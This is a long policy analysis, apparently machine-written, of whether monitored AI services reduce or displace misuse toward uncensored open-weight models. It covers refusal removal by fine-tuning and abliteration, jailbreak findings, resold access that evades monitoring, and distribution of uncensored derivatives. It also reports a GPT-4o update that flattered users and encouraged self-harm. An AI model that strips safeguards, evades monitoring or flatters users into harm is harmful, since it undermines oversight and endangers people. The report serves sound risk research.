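# Monitored AI Services and Uncensored Open-Weight Models: How Each Affects Misuse of the Other

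## Monitored services, open weights and uncensored derivatives

Most people who use artificial intelligence (AI) reach it through a service such as ChatGPT or Claude. The company runs the model on its own computers and can refuse a request, record it and close the sender's account. Other models are free to download, and anyone with suitable hardware can run them privately. People have altered thousands of these models so that they no longer refuse harmful requests. It is an open question whether the monitored services reduce or increase the harm that people do with these unmonitored models.

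A *closed model* is one that outsiders can use only through its developer's service or a licensed host. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. An *uncensored derivative* is an open-weight model that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. The *mainstream* consists of AI services whose operators apply safeguards (refusal training, filters, monitoring and account bans) and can see and stop misuse. The *fringe* consists of uncensored derivatives, and tools built on them, running where no operator monitors their use. An open-weight model is mainstream when a monitored commercial service runs it with its refusals intact, and fringe when someone has removed those refusals and runs it on a private machine.

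### What weights are and why holding them matters

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a program that does arithmetic with them. In training, the developer has the model predict text repeatedly and adjusts the weights slightly each time to improve its predictions. Further training shapes how the model answers, including which requests it refuses. The refusals are therefore stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of chemistry or programming, and anyone with a copy of the weights has both.

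A company that runs a closed model adds safeguards outside the weights, such as filters that screen requests and answers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can publish such filters with an open-weight model, but a user can trivially disable them. Removing the refusals built into the weights takes a little more work. A user can train the model further on examples of the behaviour they want (fine-tuning) or edit the weights directly to remove its capacity to refuse (abliteration).

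Neither method has to cost much. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article from the terrorism research centre CTC at West Point, cites a case in which fine-tuning on one graphics card, for under $200, cut a 70-billion-parameter model's refusal rate to about 1 percent. It also reports a pilot test in which the organisation Tech Against Terrorism sent 27 models requests for help with terrorism. Overall, the models fully refused 57 percent of the time, but two versions without safety training complied with 89 and 100 percent of the requests. Removing safeguards can damage a model's other abilities, and it gets harder as models grow. Even so, Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the process burdensome.

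It is harder to teach a model knowledge it never acquired than to remove its refusals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence review commissioned by the British government, states that removing harmful material from the training data is ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences added later. However, removing this material may also weaken useful abilities.

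Customers of a closed service, by contrast, send text and get text back without ever handling the weights. They can still look for a jailbreak, a form of words that gets past the safeguards, and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes how the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many requests in models from xAI and Google. Some developers also sell fine-tuning as a service, and in one case ten hostile examples and a few dollars were enough to remove a commercial model's safety behaviour. But the developer can repair a closed model once such a flaw is found. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model when outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million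 times a month, according to Casper and colleagues.

### Who can see what

How much of a model's use anyone can observe depends on whose computer runs the model and on who, if anyone, handles the traffic between that computer and the user. There are four common arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who can read the requests | What the model's developer sees | Who can cut the user off |
|---|---|---|---|
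| Closed service | The developer, within its own retention rules | Requests and the accounts behind them | The developer |
| Open-weight model on a commercial host | The host | Nothing, unless it is also the host | The host |
| Resold access to a closed model | The reseller and the developer | Requests, under the reseller's accounts | The reseller; the developer can close only the reseller's accounts |
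| Model on the user's own machine | The user | Nothing | Nobody |

Closed services differ in how much data they keep. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, in force since June 9, 2026, Anthropic keeps requests to its most capable models, and the answers, for 30 days on every platform, even for business customers who had previously arranged for no storage. Employees cannot read them by default, but a small group of reviewers may do so in controlled cases, such as when an automated system flags a conversation, and a log records each access. Anthropic says it keeps this data because some misuse is visible only across many requests, as when an attacker sends hundreds of variants of one prompt hoping that one will work. When its systems flag a chat as breaking the rules, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven.

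In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible business customers that it will not keep their text after processing a request, although automated checks still run on each interaction. It also previewed a system that looks for patterns across related interactions and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of an alert. If the system works as described, OpenAI will be able to detect a customer's campaign of misuse even though its staff cannot read the customer's text.

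When an open-weight model runs on a commercial host, its use is about as observable as a closed model's, but to the host rather than the developer. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, can guard its own service but cannot see how a copy on someone else's servers is used. Hosts' practices vary. OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many providers, sorts them into those that store nothing routinely, those that may keep text only to prevent abuse, and those that keep it for a stated period and may train on it. OpenRouter itself stores data about each request, such as its length, but by default not the text. It screens for child sexual abuse material, including in traffic from customers who have chosen zero retention. Keeping no logs is usually a commercial decision, which a law or a change of policy could reverse.

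*Resold access* means the use of a mainstream model through stolen accounts, illicit resellers or disguised services. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of these unofficial services, notes that developers' terms forbid the resale of access. According to Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, the reseller's server holds every prompt and reply, and the developer sees the reseller's address and accounts instead of the user's. If the developer bans an account, the reseller can soon replace it. The customer cannot be sure which model produced the answer. When requests reach the developer's servers, its refusals and filters still apply to each one, so Qian goes too far in writing that the reseller, rather than the developer, controls how the model runs. But the developer can no longer link each request to a person, so it loses much of its ability to notice when one person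 is behind many requests.

A model running on a user's own machine needs no internet connection, and there is no account, log or provider who could withdraw access. Outsiders learn about its use mainly from what users choose to disclose. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report carried by the radio station WYSU, had to rely on social media accounts, a post in a pro-ISIS chat room and an exchange on a cybercrime forum. This evidence is anecdotal, as the report acknowledges, and it leaves out users who kept quiet.

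"Unmonitorable" is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends more on how a model is run than on the model itself, though size also matters. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the social enterprise Concordia AI and Z.AI, lists "loss of visibility" among the risks of publishing weights. But it also says that the largest open-weight models take so much computing power and expertise that the risk from them is concentrated among well-resourced actors. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, too many to run on home hardware. Most people who want to use a model of that size must go through a host, which can keep logs.

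CTC at West Point treats this as a logistical barrier that could fall at any time, because someone with the means could remove such a model's safeguards and sell access to it from a permissive country. The operator could monitor its customers but would have chosen not to. For limiting harm, such a service belongs to the fringe, although a government that could reach the operator would have more options than it has against someone running a model on a private laptop.

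### What the law tolerates

Offering a mainstream AI service is lawful, and publishing open weights mostly is too. Fraud and attacks on computer networks remain crimes whichever model the offender uses. Governments supervise closed services more heavily. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers who release a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence may be exempt from some duties under EU law. But if a model poses what the law calls systemic risk, its developer must notify the Commission and take steps to ensure safety, whether the model is open or closed.

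The difference between the rules for closed and open-weight models is sharper in the United States. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026, *Wall Street Journal*) reports that the administration's voluntary scheme for testing models before release covers closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability but not open-weight models by American companies. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that, under export rules, it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The company could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Open-weight models have so far faced no such restrictions because, according to Tech Policy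 Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, nobody can contain their distribution after publication.

This tolerance may not last. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some AI safety experts expect a ban. He opposes one, arguing that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese and would keep spreading without American competition. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta joined more than 20 technology companies in urging American policymakers to avoid broad restrictions (Miller, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*). A licensing regime would also face a constitutional problem, because it is unclear whether American law treats weights as protected speech, a question Vagle (2026) discusses in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*.

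### Why people use open and uncensored models

Much of the demand for open weights has nothing to do with misuse. A hospital or law firm can run a model on its own premises without sending confidential material to an outside company. A business that builds a product on an open-weight model knows that the developer cannot change or withdraw it. Open-weight models can also cost less. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models, compares two models' costs on hacking tasks that both solved every time. At list prices, the closed Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

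Researchers need weights for work that a closed service does not permit, such as studying a model's internal computations or independently checking a developer's claims. Others adapt open models to languages that large companies neglect. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest case for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article.

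These reasons support open weights in general, but only some of them require a model without refusals. Security researchers may need a working attack to test a defence, and police may want to simulate a terrorist plot. Safeguards also annoy people by blocking innocuous requests. For example, a novelist's request for help with a convincing poisoner can look much like a request from a real one. The developer of one tool for removing refusals told NPR that he objected to a very small set of companies deciding what is acceptable. People who download an uncensored derivative for any of these purposes get the same file as people who mean harm.

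### Two claims about the effect of the mainstream

The best-known public dispute is over whether companies should release the weights of powerful models. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wants the United States to develop more open models, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, favours more caution. A separate dispute is over how monitored services affect misuse elsewhere, given that open weights already exist.

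One claim is that mainstream monitored services protect society. They meet most of the demand for AI, including demand from people with bad intentions who lack the skill or patience to run their own model, and their operators can refuse requests, keep records and ban users. The records show how people try to misuse AI. If the strongest models appear first as closed services, defenders can also use them before similar abilities become available without safeguards. AISI calls this interval "preparation time" and put it at four to seven months for hacking in its July 2026 tests.

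The opposing claim is that mainstream AI enables uncensored models. Other developers can make their models more capable by training them on the outputs of mainstream ones, a practice known as distillation. Refusals, bans and sudden withdrawals give users a reason to look elsewhere. Many people and firms also rely on AI for ordinary work, which makes restrictions on open weights costly, and a criminal's downloads do not stand out among theirs.

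The day after Anthropic's shutdown in June 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download and, according to Lawfare, marketed it on the promise of access without borders. Z.ai could not have built the model in one day in response to the shutdown, and the timing does not show how many of Anthropic's customers switched to it. But customers who wanted a substitute had one that a government order to Anthropic could not shut off.

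## How restricting one tier can raise or lower total harm

When a mainstream service tightens its rules, some of the people who misuse it give up and others look for a different tool. Criminologists call it *displacement* when blocked offenders move to another tool, place or method. If enough misusers move to the fringe and do more damage there, stricter mainstream rules increase total harm. That would be a *portfolio effect*, a change in total harm caused by one tier's effect on the other.

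### A worked example

A small model shows how much displacement it would take. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers.

Suppose tighter rules drive B misusers out of the mainstream. A share d of them move to the fringe, and the rest give up. Let h_M be the expected harm per misuser in the mainstream over a year, and h_F the expected harm per misuser in the fringe. Before the change these people caused harm of B·h_M. Afterwards they cause B·d·h_F, so:

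change in harm = B(d·h_F − h_M)

Harm falls only if d is below h_M/h_F, the break-even share.

Now let h_M be 0.02 serious incidents per misuser per year, or one for every 50 misusers, and let h_F be 0.05, or one for every 20. The break-even share is 40 percent. If the new rules drive 200 misusers out of the mainstream, they prevent 4 incidents a year there. If 25 percent of them move to the fringe, those 50 people cause 2.5 incidents a year, and total harm falls by 1.5 incidents. If 60 percent move, those 120 people cause 6 incidents, and total harm rises by 2.

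Either tier could be the more dangerous one. Nobody on the fringe refuses requests or bans users, which raises h_F, but the models there are weaker and harder to run, which lowers it. If h_F were lower than h_M, tightening would reduce harm even if everyone moved to the fringe. Some of the 200 might buy resold access, and they would need a separate harm figure.

### What the formula leaves out

Stricter rules also affect misusers who stay. Suppose 800 stay on mainstream services and the new safeguards cut the expected harm from each of them by 0.002 incidents. That prevents 1.6 incidents, so the increase of 2 in the 60 percent case shrinks to 0.4. The break-even share rises from 40 to 56 percent.

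Restricting commercial services may deprive defenders of a tool. In July 2026 autonomous AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff tried to analyse the attack with models from commercial services, but the services' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The refusals therefore probably delayed Hugging Face only a little, but a victim without suitable hardware or expertise could have lost more time. Hugging Face said the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, but it advised defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident.

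Legitimate users who follow that advice can unintentionally improve the fringe. They pay for hosting, report faults and write software that makes open-weight models easier to run, and misusers can use the same software. If 1,000 misusers are already in the fringe and these improvements raise h_F from 0.05 to 0.051, they add 1 incident among the existing misusers and 0.12 among the 120 newcomers. If hampered defenders also fail to prevent half an incident, the total increase is 2.02, almost exactly what the simple formula gave. With other numbers, the corrections would not cancel out as closely. Each could be larger than the effect of displacement, so a policymaker who counts only the people who leave could misjudge whether total harm rises or falls.

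### Why a shrinking lag matters

The *capability lag* is the time between a closed model reaching an ability and an open-weight model matching it. When the lag shrinks, someone who moves to the fringe gives up less capability, so h_F rises and the break-even share falls. The table keeps h_M at 0.02 and B at 200.

| Harm per misuser in the fringe (h_F) | Break-even share | Change if 25% move | Change if 60% move |
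|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 50% | −2.0 | +0.8 |
| 0.05 | 40% | −1.5 | +2.0 |
| 0.08 | 25% | 0 | +5.6 |

A rule that reduces harm when open-weight models are far behind can therefore stop reducing it as they catch up, even if neither the rule nor users' behaviour changes. This holds only if h_F rises faster than h_M. If better models make misusers in both tiers more dangerous by the same proportion, the break-even share does not change.

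A lag measured in months, such as AISI's estimate for hacking, does not give a value for h_F, because many people may be unable to run the model that has caught up. Tse and colleagues point out that ordinary users do not have to strip a model's safeguards themselves, because one professional team can do it and publish the result for others to download. For models small enough to run at home, the skill of the best-equipped group may therefore matter more than that of the typical misuser.

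### Three comparisons that people confuse

Two people can disagree about whether the mainstream makes misuse worse because they are comparing the present with different alternatives.

Removing the monitored mainstream entirely could also raise or lower total harm. Suppose each tier now has 1,000 misusers, who together cause 70 incidents a year at the original rates. Without the mainstream, half of its misusers move to the fringe and the rest give up, which leaves 1,500 in the fringe. If h_F stays at 0.05, they cause 75 incidents a year, 5 more than before. But the fringe may get some of its ability from the mainstream, for instance through distillation. If h_F would have been only 0.03 without that help, the 1,500 misusers cause 45 incidents, 25 fewer than with the mainstream.

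The formula addresses whether a strict mainstream is better than a lax one, which is a separate question from whether mainstream services have made the fringe more dangerous. Both can be true, because loosening mainstream safeguards now would make those services easier to misuse without taking back what the fringe has already gained.

A government that suppresses the fringe can lower total harm even if every misuser it drives out moves to the mainstream. With the same numbers, 200 misusers cause 10 incidents in the fringe but would cause 4 in the mainstream, so harm would fall by 6 incidents. If they move to another unmonitored service instead, harm may not fall at all. The calculation also leaves out what lawful users of open weights would lose.

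In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restricting open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative pushes users towards offshore providers, illicit supply chains and unaudited software. Gomes expects fewer users to leave if governments combine restrictions with subsidised access to monitored services, although people who specifically want to avoid oversight would still do so. Gomes prefers a policy of allowing wide distribution of weights and building compliance checks into the chips that run them.

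The evidence in Gomes shows that people get around restrictions, but not how many do. The paper cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. It also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, in which 69 percent said their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Neither figure measures the share of blocked users who moved elsewhere, and the employees were using public services, many of which are also monitored.

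*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) examines how long withholding a model's weights delays sophisticated attackers, opportunistic misusers and defenders. Withholding delays only people who cannot get something equivalent elsewhere. In the paper's illustrative baseline, sophisticated attackers need about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, by theft, distillation or a foreign release, and defenders need about 1.43 years. The chance that a group still lacks a substitute after t years is e^(−λt), where λ is one divided by its average waiting time. After one year, that chance is about 39 percent for sophisticated attackers and 50 percent for defenders. If the model is equally useful to both groups, publishing the weights at the start would therefore have helped defenders more.

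Opportunistic misusers complicate this result. They have few other ways to get the capability, so publication gives them nearly all of it. For the same reason, refusals that an expert can remove may still be worth including in an open-weight model if they stop enough casual misuse to justify the inconvenience to legitimate users.

Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with default safeguards came out best in 43.6 percent of them, early access for selected defenders followed by publication in 31.3 percent, permanently controlled access in 18.3 percent and minimally restricted weights in 6.8 percent. These percentages depend on the range of assumptions tested, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. Controlled access was best in 7.7 percent of combinations with a narrower range and 32.3 percent with a wider one. The model is more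 useful for identifying what a government would need to measure than for choosing a policy.

### What criminologists have measured

Clarke and Weisburd (1994), in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, describe evidence that blocking an opportunity for crime need not simply move the crime elsewhere, contrary to what many criminologists once assumed. For example, motorcycle thefts fell after Germany began enforcing helmet laws, because a thief without a helmet was conspicuous. Thieves did not shift substantially to cars or bicycles. Cars were generally harder to steal, and a bicycle is a poor substitute for someone who wants the thrill of a motorcycle.

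Clarke and Weisburd also named the opposite of displacement, a *diffusion of benefits*, in which crime falls beyond the places, targets, people or times that a measure covers. They proposed two mechanisms, deterrence and discouragement. In deterrence, offenders overestimate how far the risk of being caught extends. A bus company in the north of England put live cameras on two of its 80 double-deckers and dummy cameras on three more, and vandalism fell sharply across the whole fleet. In discouragement, offenders conclude that a type of crime is no longer worth the effort. When a housing estate replaced coin-fed gas and electricity meters in homes that had already been burgled, burglary fell in the other homes too, apparently because burglars could no longer count on finding a coin meter.

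Guerette and Bowers (2009) made one of the most comprehensive reviews of the subject. They started with more than 200 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder or less rewarding, and found 102 that allowed some check for displacement or diffusion. These contained more than 570 separate checks. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers independently recorded whether the evidence in each was consistent with either effect. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* gives the results:

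| Type of change | Checks | Displacement | Diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Tactics | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

In 13 of the studies, Guerette and Bowers could also compare the size of the effects. Where crime moved to nearby places, it rose there by less, on average, than it fell in the target area, so the measures still reduced crime overall.

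The 26 percent is the share of checks in which some displacement appeared, so it should not be used in the formula as d, the share of blocked people who moved. A study in which 5 percent of offenders moved would count as much toward the 26 percent as one in which 80 percent did. The row for tactics is the closest match to switching from one AI model to another, but it covers only 49 checks, and diffusion was rarer there than in any other row.

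Some displacement also goes undetected. Clarke and Weisburd quote the criminologist Ken Pease, who observed that if blocked burglars turned variously to robbery, cheque fraud and drug dealing, even total displacement would be hidden by normal variation in crime rates. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing adds that offenders may move to places that supply no data or to offences that are harder to detect. A private computer running an uncensored model fits that description well. An AI company that judged a wave of bans by its own logs would count users who moved to such a model as successes, along with those who gave up.

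The research is more informative about who switches. Addicts, career criminals and people who offend for money are more likely to switch than opportunists. Offenders prefer methods they already know, and they are more likely to switch when another opportunity is close by. For AI misuse, some of these conditions favor switching and others discourage it. An uncensored model may only need to be downloaded, and typing requests into it is much like using the service that banned the user. But installing it and finding the hardware takes some effort, and a casual misuser may not bother.

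Averages can mislead if the people who move are the most determined. Suppose 50 of the 200 blocked misusers are determined and cause 0.05 incidents each in the mainstream, while the other 150 cause 0.01 each. The average is still 0.02. If the 150 give up and the 50 move to the fringe, where without refusals they cause 0.10 each, the number of incidents rises from 4 to 5. This happens even though only 25 percent moved, a share that looked safe in the first example. The value of h_F should therefore be the expected harm per person who moves, which may be much higher than the average for people already there.

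It is also unclear how far a diffusion of benefits could reach into the fringe. The vandals in England did not know which buses had cameras, whereas someone running a model offline knows that the company behind it is not watching. Discouragement seems more plausible. For instance, a person who has been refused several times might decide that AI is no help with the crime they planned.

### Marginal risk

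Debates about open-weight models often centre on a related idea, *marginal risk*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as the extent to which releasing a model increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a way to assess it for open models. The analyst first describes the threat and the likely offenders, then establishes how much risk and what defences exist without open models. The next steps are to gather evidence of the risk that open models add and to estimate how easily society could defend against it. Finally, the analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions.

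Kapoor and colleagues applied these six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, from phishing to biological weapons, and found that six of the studies were incomplete. Those six did not show by themselves that open models had increased the risk, though they were not necessarily wrong.

Using this framework, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, but low for automated discovery of software vulnerabilities. Image editors already existed, but anyone could adapt an open model to depict a particular person, and others could then use it without expertise on an ordinary laptop. For software vulnerabilities, attackers already had automated tools, defenders could use the same models, and a closed service's provider might struggle to tell an attacker's request from a security researcher's.

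That second judgement dates from February 2024, when models were much weaker at hacking, and it assumed that defenders would keep having better access to the best tools. Hugging Face's trouble with commercial services shows that formal access may not be enough in an emergency. Evidence on the general question is still limited. Casper and colleagues wrote in 2026 that it remained unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones. Tse and colleagues found that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with the alternatives.

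Developers have nevertheless used the idea in release decisions. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI gave extra weight to the harm they could add to what was already available. OpenAI trained its own model to be as dangerous as possible and compared it with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which it did not train in this way. The comparison was cautious in that it would tend to overstate the harm gpt-oss added.

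The choice of baseline can matter more than the test. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the riskiest models already available. With the later baseline, each new model can appear to add little risk while the total becomes unacceptable. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* makes the same complaint, noting that if ten companies each add 1 percent in a month, the total rises by 10 percent. A fixed baseline avoids this, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that it could put a careful developer at a disadvantage when others go ahead with weaker safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the accumulation of risk across developers as an unsolved problem.

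Some companies have extended the reasoning from releasing weights to safeguards on closed services. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) found that the safety policies of at least six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred to risk relative to competitors' models. A company might therefore relax its safeguards if a rival released an equally capable model with weaker ones. OpenAI said in its policy that it would do so only if overall risk did not rise meaningfully, and that it would remain more protective than the rival.

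In the worked example, claiming that a safeguard is pointless because misusers can go elsewhere amounts to setting d at 100 percent and assuming that misusers will do at least as much harm after they switch. Williams and colleagues give reasons to doubt this. Misusers may not know which model would help them most, and switching from a closed model to an open one can be difficult. They may also gain from using two models together, each for tasks that the other refuses or cannot do. The harm done by someone who combines models this way doesn't divide neatly into h_M and h_F, because that person belongs to both tiers.

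## How uncensored models are distributed

Someone who loses access to a monitored service can switch to an uncensored model only if they can get one. How easy that is depends on the people who alter, compress and share these models.

### From release to application

An uncensored model usually starts as an open-weight model that refuses harmful requests, published by a company such as Meta or Alibaba. Someone then modifies the model so it no longer refuses these requests and uploads the result, usually to Hugging Face.

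Many altered versions are too large for an ordinary computer, so other people compress them by storing each weight with less precision. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks a model with 8 billion parameters from about 16 gigabytes to about 4, usually with a modest loss of quality. The 16-bit version needs a good graphics card, while the 4-bit version can run on many laptops.

Someone may then upload a compressed copy to a registry, a catalogue from which users can download and start a model with a single command. Finally, an application, such as a chat program or a hacking tool, passes the user's requests to the model. The user may never learn which model the application uses or who altered it.

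### Producers and redistributors

For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the AI security company 10a Labs traced this chain on Hugging Face and on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Its researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 terms that suggest missing safeguards, some in Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. They found 17,727 candidate repositories from January 2024 to early March 2026. A repository is a page that holds a set of files, usually one version of one model. OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted the candidates and discarded 30 percent as false matches. The remaining 12,360 were 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, and a smaller number of merged models and harmful training datasets. Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting against human judgement, so its error rate is unknown.

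These totals give an average of 2.4 compressed copies per original, but the copies are unevenly spread. One producer's 192 originals have about 1,800 copies, an average of more than nine each. Without that producer, the average falls to about 1.9. Many other originals may have no copies.

10a Labs distinguishes producers, who remove a model's refusals, from redistributors, who compress the modified models and post them again. It counted at least 1,055 producers and 1,011 redistributors, and only 24 percent of the producers also redistributed. Most producers (61 percent) had published a single model. Redistribution is far more concentrated, with three accounts making 52 percent of the compressed copies and the largest making 36 percent by itself. That account takes requests from the public and has automated much of the work. Another of the three describes itself as part of the same team, so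 the 52 percent may come from only two independent operations. Producers and redistributors did not appear to coordinate, and they don't need to, because anyone can download the files that redistributors work from.

Chinese models were the basis of 1 percent of new uncensored uploads in early 2024 and 55 percent in the spring of 2025, and their share has since varied between 43 and 51 percent. 10a Labs attributes the rise to the availability of Chinese models rather than to any preference for them. Figures for modified models in general support this explanation. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that Chinese models were the basis of 70 percent of all new derivatives by February 2026, up from 10 percent in November 2023. The comparison is rough because the report left out compressed copies, but it gives no sign that people who remove refusals favour Chinese models more than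 other modifiers do.

### What automation changed

Until late 2025, according to 10a Labs, removing refusals took a working knowledge of how models operate internally. A free tool then reduced the job to one command. Producers published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before that and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of producers grew from roughly 640 to 1,055.

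The tool probably does not explain the whole increase. It accounted for 54 percent of new originals in early 2026, which leaves about 155 of the 338 not attributed to it, still well above 89. Some of those 155 may also have been made with the tool, since 21 percent of all the originals carried no information about the method. New open-weight releases may also have contributed. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found that uploads of altered models tended to jump after major releases and that their growth slowed in mid-2025, when fewer notable models appeared.

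A person who already has one altered version of a model gains little from a tenth, so a rise from 89 to 338 does not make misusers almost four times as capable. The extra versions matter more if some are of models that nobody had altered before, or if they shorten the wait between a model's release and its first uncensored version.

### Ease of installation

10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended an uncensored model. Developers published about 30 a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth accelerated in mid-2025, several months before the automated tool appeared and around the time one registry became mature and easy to use. The instructions for 43 percent of the applications mention that registry, and those for 14 percent mention downloading directly from Hugging Face.

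The choice of models follows the same pattern. One family of altered models, which the registry offers by default, powers 499 (30 percent) of the applications. Models from the producer whose work led to 1,800 compressed copies power only 109. 10a Labs concludes that application growth depends more on how easily developers can install a model than on how many models exist.

The difference between the two producers is better evidence for this than the timing, although the first producer is also unusually prolific and well known. Much else changed in 2025, and part of the increase may come from a general boom in AI software, since 10a Labs did not compare its figures with the growth of applications built on ordinary models. The data also end about four months after the automated tool appeared, which may be too soon to see what developers would do with the additional models.

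If the conclusion is right, the number of blocked users who switch to uncensored models depends more on convenience than on how many such models exist. Some applications require no installation. 10a Labs found 110 that connect to the messaging service Telegram, where a user can write to the model in a chat.

Companies have begun to sell online access to uncensored models. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 available through OpenRouter. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* that by September 2026 a company was selling subscriptions to models without refusals. 10a Labs describes another company that sells access to both well-known closed models and uncensored ones. That company commissioned an altered model from a producer, and redistributors then made 73 repackaged versions of it. Customers of such services have less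 privacy than they would if they ran a model locally.

### What the applications are for

10a Labs classified 411 of the applications, or 25 percent, as explicitly malicious. Its definition of malicious covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also "content that specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could include legal erotic fiction. It classified the other 75 percent as ambiguous and none as harmless, although 37 percent of all the applications were general chatbots and 16 percent processed documents. The 25 percent is therefore a poor estimate of the share of developers with criminal purposes.

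*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower share. Two security professionals examined applications on GitHub by hand and identified 229 that ran on uncensored models. They judged most of them benign and 14, or 6 percent, malicious. Of the 14, eleven offered role-play and three offered storytelling, with sexual or otherwise offensive content, and one imitated Hitler. The two studies cover different periods and use different criteria for what counts as malicious, and neither shows how much the applications are used. Those in the 10a Labs study averaged about seven stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks.

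Lin and colleagues' evidence of criminal interest in uncensored models comes mostly from underground forums. They searched three forums for the names of uncensored models and found 32 relevant listings, which mentioned 61 models. Twenty of the listings promoted applications. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to set up a private substitute for the chatbots that criminals sell to one another. The listings show that people on these forums want uncensored models and help each other use them, but not how many readers followed the advice or whether anyone committed a crime with the result.

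Lin and colleagues also identified 52 websites that ran on uncensored models. Sexual role-play was the most common service, offered by 37 sites, while 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. One role-play site had more than 14,000 active users and had reportedly offered prompts involving child sexual abuse. It renamed its models, apparently to hide their origin. Of the 52 sites, 71 percent also offered closed models or models with their safeguards intact, so many customers could use these and uncensored models through one account.

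### What altered models will answer

To measure the effect of the alteration, Sokhansanj sent 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and five unaltered ones. The unaltered models complied with 19.2 percent of the requests on average and the altered models with 80.0 percent. (10a Labs quotes 74.1 percent, from an earlier version of the study.) For harmful instructions, a category that includes writing a phishing script, compliance rose from almost zero to more than 75 percent. Larger altered models did not consistently comply more than smaller ones. GPT-5 graded the answers. Sokhansanj checked 300 of them by hand and agreed with GPT-5 on whether the model had complied in 99.7 percent of cases.

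Lin and colleagues found a similar gap with a different set of 55 requests. Uncensored models answered 69 percent without a refusal, compared with 23 percent for models with safeguards.

Sokhansanj counted partial answers as compliance and did not measure whether an answer would work, so compliance does not necessarily mean useful help. The requests also varied greatly in seriousness, from making methamphetamine at home to writing a poem in praise of Taiwan's sovereignty, which is a problem mainly under Chinese rules. The comparison is not strictly a before-and-after test, because many of the altered models came from originals that were not among the five. One of those five complied with 39 percent of the requests, which raised their average to 19.2 percent. All five were open-weight models running without outside filters, so that average is not an estimate for services such as ChatGPT.

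### What the counts measure

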